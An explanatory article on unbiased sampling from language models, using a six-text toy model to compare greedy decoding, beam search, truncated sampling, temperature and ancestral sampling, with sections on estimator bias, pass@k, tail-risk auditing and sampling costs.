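# Unbiased sampling from language models: how ancestral, arithmetic, rejection, importance and Markov chain methods show the range of what a model can produce

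## A model's output distribution and what "unbiased" means

A language model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a probability to every text it could write. Users of chatbots and coding assistants, which run on such models, normally see one reply, which gives little idea of what else the model could have written or how likely each alternative was. Unbiased sampling is a family of methods for finding this out by drawing texts, or estimating quantities, according to the model's own probabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation, or, “Monte Carlo”* (2024), a course handout, traces the statistics behind these methods to Los Alamos in the 1940s, where Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann began running random simulations on the first electronic computers and adopted the code name "Monte Carlo".

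### From tokens to whole texts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. One special token marks the end of the text.

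The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ,

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\; p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})\; p(\text{end} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

Every factor also depends on the prompt, but the notation can omit the prompt because it stays fixed. The output distribution is the probability that the model gives to each complete text after that prompt, with the next-token probabilities exactly as the network computes them. Chat products often sharpen or trim those probabilities before drawing a token, and when they do, they sample from a different distribution.

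It is easy to compute p(x) for one given text but infeasible to compute it for every possible text, which is why people sample. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, by Aboulalaâ's count.

Even if a model's next-token probabilities add up to 1 at every step, the probabilities of all finite texts can add up to less than 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives a two-letter example in which the letter b, once written, rules out both the letter a and the end marker. Any text containing b then runs on forever, which leaves the finite texts with a total probability below 1. A model that stops with probability 1 is called tight. According to Aboulalaâ, the usual families of models are provably tight, and real systems cut texts off at a maximum length anyway, so the problem rarely matters in practice.

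### A model with six texts

A toy model is small enough to check by hand. Its first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If the first token is A, the second is w (0.40), x (0.30), y (0.25) or z (0.05). If the first is B, the second is w (0.80) or z (0.20). The text ends after the second token. The last column of the table concerns the constraint "the text ends in z".

| Text | Product | Output probability | Target probability under "ends in z" |
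|---|---|---|---|
| Aw | 0.6 × 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Ax | 0.6 × 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Ay | 0.6 × 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Az | 0.6 × 0.05 | 0.03 | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 |
| Bw | 0.4 × 0.80 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Bz | 0.4 × 0.20 | 0.08 | 8/11 ≈ 0.73 |

### Three different things to want

Someone who asks for the capital of a country wants one text, and the obvious candidate is the most probable one. In the toy model that is Bw, which is easy to find among only six texts. In general, however, finding the most probable complete text is NP-hard, as Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*. This means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The most probable text may also be a poor guide to what the model usually writes. In the toy model, 68% of draws are something other than Bw, and for long texts the gap is much larger. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for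 Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence of flips is all heads, but a long sequence will almost surely contain about 30% tails.

A software tester who needs a few hundred varied inputs wants a representative set, which includes rare texts in proportion to their probability. A hundred independent draws from the toy model would contain around 32 copies of Bw, 24 of Aw, and perhaps three of Az.

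The probability that a model writes a certain kind of text is the sum of the probabilities of all texts of that kind. Texts ending in w have probability 0.24 + 0.32 = 0.56, although no single text has a probability above 0.32. The same sum gives the probability of an answer that a model can word in many ways. *Sample What You Say* (2026) defines a model's outcome distribution this way, adding up the probabilities of all responses that lead to the same outcome. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) points out that responses can't always be sorted cleanly into outcomes. For example, "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" clearly belong together, but it is unclear where "probably heads" belongs.

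More generally the number may be the average of any function f over the output distribution, such as the average length of a reply. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, write it as

$$\theta = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x),$$

and the probability of a kind of text is the special case where f is 1 for texts of that kind and 0 for all others.

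Confusing these goals can do serious damage. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always taking the likeliest next token, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The two figures measure different things, and a safety audit that reports only the 1.6% leaves out the more useful one.

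Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove that no single procedure is optimal for all the goals they formalise. If the goal is one correct sequence, only deterministic procedures, or random ones that choose only among the best answers, are optimal. If the goal is new text that follows the distribution, plain random sampling is optimal, and a deterministic procedure does as badly as their measure allows.

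### Exact, unbiased, consistent

An exact sample is a text drawn with exactly its target probability. If the target is the toy model's output distribution, every exact sample, including the first, has a 3% chance of being Az.

The other two terms describe estimators, which are procedures for calculating a number from draws. An estimator is unbiased if its average over endlessly repeated runs equals the true value, however few draws each run uses. An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the number of draws in a run grows, though it may be biased at any finite number of draws.

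The simplest estimator is both unbiased and consistent. It estimates q, the probability that a text ends in z, as the share of b independently drawn texts that do. The Carnegie Mellon University handout proves both properties by scoring each draw 1 if it ends in z and 0 if not. Each score has expected value q, so their average does too, and the estimator is unbiased. The variance of the average is q(1 − q)/b, which shrinks to zero as b grows, so the estimator is also consistent. In the toy model q is 0.11, and a hundred draws give a standard error of about 0.03, so an estimate of 0.08 is not unusual. With a single draw the estimate can only be 0 or 1, so an unbiased estimator can still give results far from q.

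The first half of the proof never uses independence. This is where exact sampling and unbiased estimation come apart.

The probabilities for the toy model's first token can be laid out on a line from 0 to 1, with A covering the first 0.6 and B the rest. A single point fixed at 0.5 always lands on A, so the estimate of A's probability from that point is always 1. The scheme is therefore biased, but it is consistent, because adding more evenly spaced points brings the estimate towards 0.6. *Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2023) uses an example with the same numbers to show this bias, and removes it by shifting all the points by one shared random amount, wrapping around at the end of the line.

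With two points half a unit apart, the shifted scheme gives A twice with probability 0.2 and one of each with probability 0.8. The average share of A is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which matches A's true probability, and its variance is a third of what two independent draws would give. Each token on its own is an exact sample, but the two are not independent, because B never comes up twice. Using such pairs to estimate how often two users get the same first token would therefore give 0.20 instead of the correct 0.52.

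Dependence between samples can also make an average less accurate. If we draw one text and copy it nine times, the average over all ten is still unbiased, but adding more copies never makes it more accurate.

Weighted draws depart further from exact sampling, since even a single draw may have the wrong probability. Suppose a fair coin picks the first token of the toy model and the model supplies the second. Bz now turns up 10% of the time instead of 8%, and Az 2.5% instead of 3%. To compensate, count each text starting with A as 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 texts and each text starting with B as 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The expected weighted share of texts ending in z is then

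$$0.025 \times 1.2 + 0.10 \times 0.8 = 0.11,$$

the correct value, from texts that appear at the wrong rates. Re and colleagues state the general condition: the distribution one draws from must be able to produce every text that contributes to the answer.

Exact samples do not make every estimate unbiased. In the toy model, the chance that two independent draws give the same text is the sum of the squared probabilities, about 0.22. A natural way to estimate it from ten exact draws is to square each text's observed share and add the results, but this gives 0.30 on average. The bias comes entirely from the calculation done after sampling. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of draws, so the estimator is consistent.

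### The target under a constraint

Often the user wants only texts that obey a rule: valid computer code, a line of twelve syllables, a sentence containing a given word. A constraint C is a rule that a text either satisfies or breaks, so it amounts to a set of permitted texts. The target distribution is the distribution one wants samples from. Without a constraint it can simply be the output distribution. With one, it is

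$$p(x \mid C) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in C]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in C].$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 for permitted texts and 0 for the others. Z is the probability that the model satisfies the constraint unaided, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) requires an exact method to satisfy the constraint and otherwise preserve the model's distribution, so the relative probabilities of permitted texts must not change. A target can also reweight texts by a score without forbidding any.

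For "ends in z", Z = 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11, so the target probabilities are 3/11 for Az and 8/11 for Bz. Bz is still 8/3 times as probable as Az, as it was before the constraint. But constraining the end of the text also changes how likely each first token is. The model alone starts with A 60% of the time, while under the target A comes first only 27% of the time, because A is so seldom followed by z.

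Z can be very small in practice. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B followed the required grammar in 2 of 500 attempts to write test files for the database program SQLite. That suggests a Z of about 0.004, but with only two successes the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.003.

Calculating Z exactly is generally infeasible. Some constraints are easy to handle. For "begins with B", one can write B and let the model continue. Constraints on how a text ends can be much harder, as Pachet and Roy show by constructing a model that writes m random bits and checks them against a logical formula. If the bits satisfy the formula, the model stops; otherwise it writes one more token first. The probability that it stops right after m bits is the number of solutions to the formula divided by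 2ᵐ. Anyone who could compute Z exactly, even for a constraint as simple as "has exactly this length", could therefore count the solutions of any logical formula, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP problems. This worst-case result applies only to exact calculation, so one can still estimate Z by drawing texts and counting how many satisfy the constraint, as with the SQLite files.

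### Unbiased with respect to what

The true value here is the value under the model. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) uses "unbiased sample" to mean one drawn from a translation model according to the model's own probabilities. Pachet and Roy distinguish between skew that a model picks up from its training data and computational bias, which arises when a procedure for generating text distorts the distribution of a fixed model. Unbiased sampling removes the computational bias but still reproduces the skew from the training data.

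If a model stereotypes nurses as women in nine stories out of ten, an exact sampler will reproduce that rate. Exact sampling doesn't correct factual errors either. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They also cite work in which models favoured heads even when the prompt said the coin was fair. Aboulalaâ interprets high probability as meaning that a text is typical, not that it is correct. How well output probabilities reflect what a model has learned is a separate question.

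A sample can be faithful to the model's distribution and still be poor writing. Eikema and Aziz draw samples to test the model, and do not expect one random sample to be a better translation than the output of a search for the most probable one. If a large set of samples fails to match statistics of the training data, such as average sentence length, then the model fits its data poorly. The output of a search cannot show this, because a search can return short sentences even when the model's distribution has the right average length.

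## What greedy decoding, beam search and truncated sampling leave out

Most software that runs a language model either searches for a probable text or alters the next-token probabilities before sampling, rather than drawing directly from the output distribution. Both approaches have good practical reasons behind them, but each leaves out some of what the model can write. The toy model is small enough that we can see exactly what is left out.

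### Searching for a probable text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the toy model it takes A (0.6), then w (0.40), and returns Aw, which has probability 0.24. The most probable text is Bw, at 0.32. Greedy decoding misses it because B is the less probable first token and it never revisits a choice. Every run gives the same text, so repeating it adds no information. The user learns only that the model can write Aw and, if the software reports token probabilities, how probable Aw is.

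Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, the beam width, instead of one. At each step it extends all of them by every possible token and keeps the most probable results. With a width of 2, it keeps both A and B, extends them to six texts, and returns Bw and Aw. These two include the most probable text and together cover 0.56 of the probability. But beam search never returns Bz, which the model produces in 8% of draws. Bz ranks fifth, so the beam width would have to be at least 5 to include it. A randomised variant, stochastic beam search, can return any text.

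Every added token lowers a text's probability, so beam search tends to favour short texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to divide the log-probability by the length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1. The search then no longer ranks texts by their probability under the model.

### Altering the next-token probabilities

Truncated sampling deletes some of the possible next tokens, rescales the rest and draws from them. The methods differ in which tokens they delete.

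Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. With k = 2, the toy model can no longer produce y or z after A, but it can still produce z after B, where there are only two options. Ay (0.15) becomes impossible, while the less probable Bz (0.08) remains possible. Rescaling also raises Aw from 0.24 to 0.34, which makes it more probable than Bw.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p, so the number of tokens it keeps varies from step to step. With p = 0.9, it keeps w, x and y after A, because their probabilities add up to 0.95, and drops z. After B, w has a probability of only 0.80, so z stays. Az is now impossible and Bz still has a probability of 0.08, so the probability of a text ending in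 z falls from 0.11 to 0.08.

Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. At a fraction of 0.1 it deletes nothing from the toy model, and at 0.2 it gives the same result as nucleus sampling at 0.9.

Temperature changes the next-token probabilities without removing any tokens. It divides the network's scores by a number T before the softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared before rescaling, so the probability that the first token is A rises from 0.6 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692.

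It would be natural to assume that this gives the same result as squaring the probability of each whole text and rescaling once. It doesn't. Squaring whole texts gives A a weight of

$$0.6^2 \times (0.40^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.36 \times 0.315 = 0.1134$$

and B a weight of

$$0.4^2 \times (0.80^2 + 0.20^2) = 0.16 \times 0.68 = 0.1088,$$

so A comes first with probability 0.510. The factors 0.315 and 0.68 measure how concentrated the continuations are, and token-by-token temperature loses them because it rescales at every step. As T approaches zero, token-by-token temperature turns into greedy decoding and always gives Aw, while sharpening whole texts always gives Bw. Sampling from the sharpened whole-text distribution is harder, and is one use of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

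| Text | Output distribution | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Temperature 0.5, token by token | Whole texts squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aw | 0.24 | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.352 | 0.259 |
| Ax | 0.18 | 0.257 | 0.189 | 0.198 | 0.146 |
| Ay | 0.15 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.101 |
| Az | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Bw | 0.32 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.290 | 0.461 |
| Bz | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

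Any text that a truncated sampler produces is also possible without truncation, so one harmful answer under nucleus sampling proves that the model can produce it. But even a million harmless answers are no evidence about texts that truncation excludes, such as Az, and reweighting the samples cannot recover those texts. Sampling with temperature alone keeps every text possible, and someone who knows the token probabilities can correct the frequencies.

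### The empty translation

The best-known evidence against choosing the most probable text comes from machine translation, where beam search was the standard method. Researchers had noticed that wider beams, which search more thoroughly, often produced worse translations. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the translation that the model rated most probable. They started from the translation that beam search found and explored the alternatives one branch at a time, abandoning a branch as soon as its probability fell below that of the best complete translation so far. This never discards the most probable translation, because adding tokens cannot raise a branch's probability.

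Exact search, which finds a model's most probable translation, returned an empty translation for 51.8% of the 2,169 sentences in an English–German news test. It scored 2.1 on BLEU, which rates overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, while beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3. Beam search did well only because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. With a width of 100, it still failed for 53.6%. A larger model did better, but 25.8% of its most probable translations were also empty.

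An empty translation can be more probable than a good one because each token lowers the probability of the whole. Suppose that a good translation has 30 tokens and that the model gives each of them a probability of 0.7, so the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. If the model gives even a 1 in 10,000 chance to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable. The effect should be stronger for longer sentences, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty translation was the most probable output for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

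They treated the result as a serious fault in the models. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still far too short. Length normalisation fixed the lengths, but exact search then scored 36.4 on the part of the test where they could run it, still slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

Eikema and Aziz put much of the blame on the goal of finding the most probable text. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples per sentence. On held-out sentences from the training domain, the empty translation appeared at least once for between 7.2% and 29.1% of inputs, depending on the language pair. For those inputs, it appeared an average of 1.2 times. So the most probable text can appear only about once in 1,000 samples.

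The models also spread their probability thinly over many translations. On the same held-out sentences, the distinct translations among the 1,000 samples together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average. For Sinhala and Nepali sentences from outside the training domain, they covered less than 1%, and the beam search output was among the samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of inputs. Beam search outputs scored higher on quality than a single random sample, but they tended to be shorter than human translations and to match the word statistics of the training data less well than the samples did.

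Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the sampled translation that is most similar, on average, to the other samples. Searching for the most probable text is the special case in which only an exact match counts as similar, which makes little sense when a sentence has thousands of acceptable translations. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also argues that a model should be judged on its whole distribution, but examines why the most probable text is bad and whether search can still be useful.

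The percentages come from small translation systems and would not carry over to current chat models, whose later training concentrates probability on preferred answers, as Aboulalaâ notes. But the arithmetic still applies to any long text that can be worded in many ways.

### Loops and tails

In open-ended writing, searching for the most probable text often leads to a different failure, repetition. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. This happened in 73.66% of texts with greedy decoding, 28.94% with beam search of width 16, and 0.28% of the human texts. Each repetition made the next one more probable, so loops tended to continue.

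A better search would not have helped, because the repetitive texts were already far more probable than human writing. The model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step, was 12.38 on human text and 1.48 on beam search text.

Plain sampling almost never looped (0.22%), but its text was often incoherent, and its perplexity of 22.73 was higher than that of human text. The gap is a fault in the model, which unbiased sampling reveals and truncation hides. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 lowered perplexity to 13.13 and kept repetition at 0.36%.

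According to Aboulalaâ, models put so much probability on bad tokens because of their training objective. The penalty for a text that occurs in the data grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero, but there is no separate penalty for giving a little probability to texts that don't occur. The model therefore spreads small amounts of probability very widely. If implausible tokens had a total probability of 3% at every step, for example, a text of 500 tokens would contain about fifteen of them on average, and the chance of it containing none would be 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4 million. Even one bad token can derail the rest of the text, because the model continues from whatever is already there.

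Truncation also has a theoretical argument in its favor. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language, though the discarded tokens may have one too. The paper's method uses a known limit on what the network's last layer can express to identify some tokens with nonzero true probability without a threshold.

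Truncated sampling gives most texts a probability of exactly zero. Holtzman and colleagues scored sampling methods by combining human ratings with the model's probabilities, in a score meant to penalise both poor quality and missing variety. In early trials, the truncated methods scored close to 0 because of the texts they excluded, so the researchers mixed 10% of the untruncated distribution back in before scoring. Nucleus sampling with this mixture scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for plain sampling. The missing texts hardly matter to a writer who wants one good story, but a safety tester looking for rare harmful answers may need them.

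### Settings in 2025 and 2026

According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had stopped using beam search by 2026 and normally sampled at random with a temperature and nucleus truncation. Developers of models with downloadable weights publish recommended settings. DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) lists the same values for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, plus a top-k of 20. These settings both sharpen and truncate the model's distribution.

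Repetition is still a concern, especially for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that low temperatures make such a model more likely to get stuck in a loop, and that developers usually suggest values between 0.6 and 1. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns of looping at lower values.

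Developers of closed models have been taking away users' control over temperature, top-p and top-k. Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either the temperature or top-p, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores all three settings, as does Claude 5 Sonnet (*Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*). Google has deprecated them too, according to the software developer Schmalbach. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores them, and later models are due to reject requests that contain them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) encountered the same trend with OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and set reasoning parameters instead of a temperature for the most advanced models.

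The companies don't disclose which sampling settings their chat products use, so an outsider who collects a thousand replies can't tell whether they come from the model's output distribution or from an altered version of it. A researcher who can download a model's weights can turn the alterations off.

### What a search can prove

Beam search has one advantage over sampling, which is that it returns distinct texts with known probabilities that can be added up. In the toy model, a beam of width 2 returns Bw and Aw, so the model must end its text in w at least 56% of the time, which is also the exact value. A hundred random draws would give an estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. For texts ending in z, the same beam gives a lower bound of 0, which provides no information.

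Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use such bounds to measure how much a model has memorised. They give it 50 tokens of a text from its training data and ask how likely it is to produce the next 50 almost word for word, with at most five token edits. The probability of the exact wording is easy to compute, but there are too many near matches to check one by one. There are more than 10¹² even if only two tokens may be substituted.

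The method runs a beam search of width 20, which returns up to 800 continuations, and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original text. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of reproducing the exact wording and at least a 72% chance of coming close. Greedy decoding gave a slightly different wording, so the usual test for exact memorisation would have missed the passage. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples, while a reliable estimate by sampling can take around 100,000 samples when the probability is near 0.001.

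The method works well here because memorised text is unusually predictable. For 50 tokens to have a joint probability of 0.001, they must average about 0.87 each, so almost all of them must be among the model's top choices, which are the ones beam search explores. If an event is spread over many improbable texts, such as all the ways to word a piece of bad advice, the bound may be close to zero even though the event is common.

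The bounds of Cooper and colleagues also apply to sampling with top-k = 40, which can make a surviving text more probable than it is under the output distribution. In the toy model, top-k with k = 2 raises the probability of Aw from 0.24 to 0.343, so the truncated probability is not a lower bound on the original. Running the search on the unaltered probabilities avoids this problem.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of search, which can also give an upper bound. It always extends the most probable unfinished text and checks each finished text against a rule. The lower bound is the total probability of the texts that pass, and the upper bound is the total probability of everything that has not yet failed. For "ends in z", the bounds start at 0 and 1. The four most probable texts all fail, which lowers the upper bound to 0.11. Checking Bz and Az then raises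 the lower bound to 0.11, so the answer is exact.

The researchers tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task and called a prompt risky if the model broke the rule more than 10% of the time. On toxicity, their search proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the computation. But that sampling method also had to give guaranteed bounds, which it did by adding up the probabilities of the different texts it drew. The comparison did not include an ordinary estimate with a margin of error, which is what most people would use sampling for.

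The bounds can also remain wide. For Qwen3-4B, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic reply averaged 0.68 and 0.91, even though replies were limited to 32 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more computation when replies are longer or more varied.

Some researchers use beam search for estimates rather than bounds. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measure how sure a model is of a short answer by how much the answer differs from the alternatives. Sampling the alternatives is wasteful because, among ten samples per question, 30% to 50% of the short answers were duplicates. They instead take the ten answers from a beam search and weight each by its probability, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. They report consistent improvements on six sets of questions. The estimate doesn't vary from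 run to run, but it is biased because the rescaling treats the ten answers as the only possible ones.

They also state that the beam is guaranteed to have a smaller mean squared error than ten random draws if it covers more than 84.2% of the probability, as it did for 22.7% of questions in their test. This threshold is too low because the derivation uses the largest possible sampling variance instead of the smallest. Suppose the beam covers 87%, every answer in it agrees with the chosen answer, and every answer outside it disagrees. The true rate of disagreement is 0.13 and the beam's estimate is 0, so its squared error is 0.0169. Ten random draws have an expected squared error of 0.0113. The guarantee holds above 10/11, or about 91%.

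A small average error can also be misleading about rare texts. In the toy model, the rescaled beam of width 2 estimates the share of texts ending in z as 0, an error of 0.11. That is smaller than the typical error of two random draws, 0.22, even though the beam will never return a text that ends in z.

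## Ancestral sampling: independent draws, their assumptions and their cost

Ancestral sampling generates a text by drawing each token at random from the model's unaltered next-token probabilities. Doing this many times is the obvious way to find texts that a beam search misses. It is the simplest unbiased method, and the others exist mainly because it can take a lot of computation.

### Drawing one token at a time

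The program feeds the prompt to the model and gets the probabilities of all possible first tokens. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and feeds the longer text back in to get the probabilities for the second token. It repeats this until it draws the end marker. Aboulalaâ explains that the method is called ancestral sampling because the program draws each token only after its "ancestors", the tokens it depends on.

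To draw a token, the program can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw a uniform random number, and choose the token whose stretch contains it. In the toy model, B's stretch runs from 0.6 to 1, so a first random number of 0.7 selects B. After B, the stretch for z runs from 0.8 to 1, so a second random number of 0.85 selects z, and the text is Bz.

Programs on graphics chips often use the Gumbel-max trick instead, which samples from the same distribution. The program adds independent random noise, −log(−log U) with U uniform between 0 and 1, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This is equivalent to giving each token a random arrival time, with a rate proportional to its probability, and picking the earliest, so each token is picked with exactly its own probability. The program needs no running total over the vocabulary, so it can process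 all tokens at once.

The proof that ancestral sampling is exact takes two lines. Write x₁ to xₙ for the tokens of a text, with the end marker as the last. The chain rule of probability gives the chance of drawing that text, and N runs with separate random numbers multiply:

$$P(\text{draw} = x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = p(x),$$

$$P(\text{draws} = x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x^{(i)}).$$

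The second line fails if the runs share anything random. For example, two runs that start from the same seed, the number that initialises the random number generator, produce the same text. Asking a chatbot the same question ten times in one conversation doesn't give independent draws either, because each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next. Each draw has to start from the same prompt in a fresh conversation.

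### How many draws it takes

If a text, or a kind of text, has probability p, the chance that N independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ. It therefore appears at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Az has p = 0.03, so a hundred draws give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For small p, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p draws.

Measuring how common something is takes far more draws than seeing it once. Dividing the standard error of the observed share, √(p(1 − p)/N), by p gives the relative error,

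$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

For small p, this relative error is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of hits, so an error of 10% requires about a hundred hits, however rare the event is.

| Probability | Draws for a 95% chance of one hit | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 ("ends in z") | 26 | 809 |
| 0.03 (Az) | 99 | 3,200 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 10 million |

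If an event never appears in a sample, the sample still gives an upper bound on its probability, p. If p is 3/N, the chance of no hits in N draws is about e⁻³, or 5%. After N draws without a hit, p is therefore below about 3/N at 95% confidence. This means that any larger p would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time, not that p has a 95% chance of being below 3/N.

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers for each request in their safety tests. If all 10,000 are harmless, the probability of a harmful answer is below about 0.0003, but a service that receives the same request a million times could still give 300 harmful answers. The bound applies to one request at a time. If a tester tries a hundred requests and each has a true rate of exactly 3/N, about five will by luck produce no harmful answers. Estimating the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared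 is harder, because nobody has specified in advance what to look for.

### The chance of success in k attempts

For tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent draws is correct. They also use it to compare models before and after training. If each draw is correct with probability q, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The usual experiment makes n draws, more than k, and counts the c correct ones. The unbiased estimate is

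$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k draws that contain no correct answer. Any k of the n draws, chosen without looking at the results, are k independent draws, so they include a correct answer with probability pass@k. The estimate is unbiased because it averages over all such groups. With n = 100, c = 2 and k = 10, the formula gives 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) = 0.191.

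Substituting the observed success rate c/n for q in 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ instead gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183. This plug-in estimate is too low on average because it is the chance of at least one success when one picks k results from the n with replacement. The same result can then come up twice, which leaves fewer different attempts in the group.

The toy model shows the bias. If "ends in z" counts as success, q = 0.11 and pass@2 is 0.208. Two draws contain one success with probability 0.196 and two with probability 0.012. The unbiased formula gives 1 in both cases, for an average of 0.208. The plug-in version gives 0.75 for one success and 1 for two, for an average of 0.159.

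On a single problem, chance affects the estimate more than the choice of formula does. With one success in a hundred samples instead of two, the unbiased estimate for k = 10 falls to 0.100, and with three it rises to 0.273. Averaging over hundreds of problems reduces this noise but not a formula's bias, so the unbiased formula is worth using.

### What the draws cost

Ten million draws would take a very long time one after another, but independent draws can run in parallel. Vilnis and colleagues point out that ancestral sampling turns each random seed into a text independently, whereas a beam search split across several machines has to synchronise them at every step to rank the unfinished texts. Running draws together also uses the hardware more efficiently, because a chip can read the model's parameters from memory once per step and apply them to a whole batch.

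The draws can also share the work of processing the prompt. The network's intermediate results for each prompt token don't depend on later tokens, so a program can compute them once, store them, and start every draw from the stored copy.

Commercial prices reflect this saving. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $0.20 for input read from a stored copy, and $40 for output. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt and discounts each later use.

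With a 2,000-token prompt and 500-token replies, 300,000 draws at the Claude prices would cost about $6,000 for output, plus $120 for the prompt if it is stored or $4,800 if it isn't. That many draws would give a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability 0.00001 at least once. Measuring the event's probability to within 10% would take ten million draws and cost about $204,000, nearly all of it for output, because each reply has to be generated separately.

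Many of the draws will be repeats. Ten draws from the toy model contain only 4.4 different texts on average. The repeats help in estimating a frequency because they show how common each text is. But more than half of the ten draws are wasted if someone only wants to see different texts, or can already look up each text's probability.

### Sampling from the model's own distribution

The formulas assume that each draw comes from the output distribution. That requires a temperature of 1, no truncation, no length limit that cuts texts short, and no prompt text that the user doesn't know about. A default setting can break any of these conditions without the user noticing.

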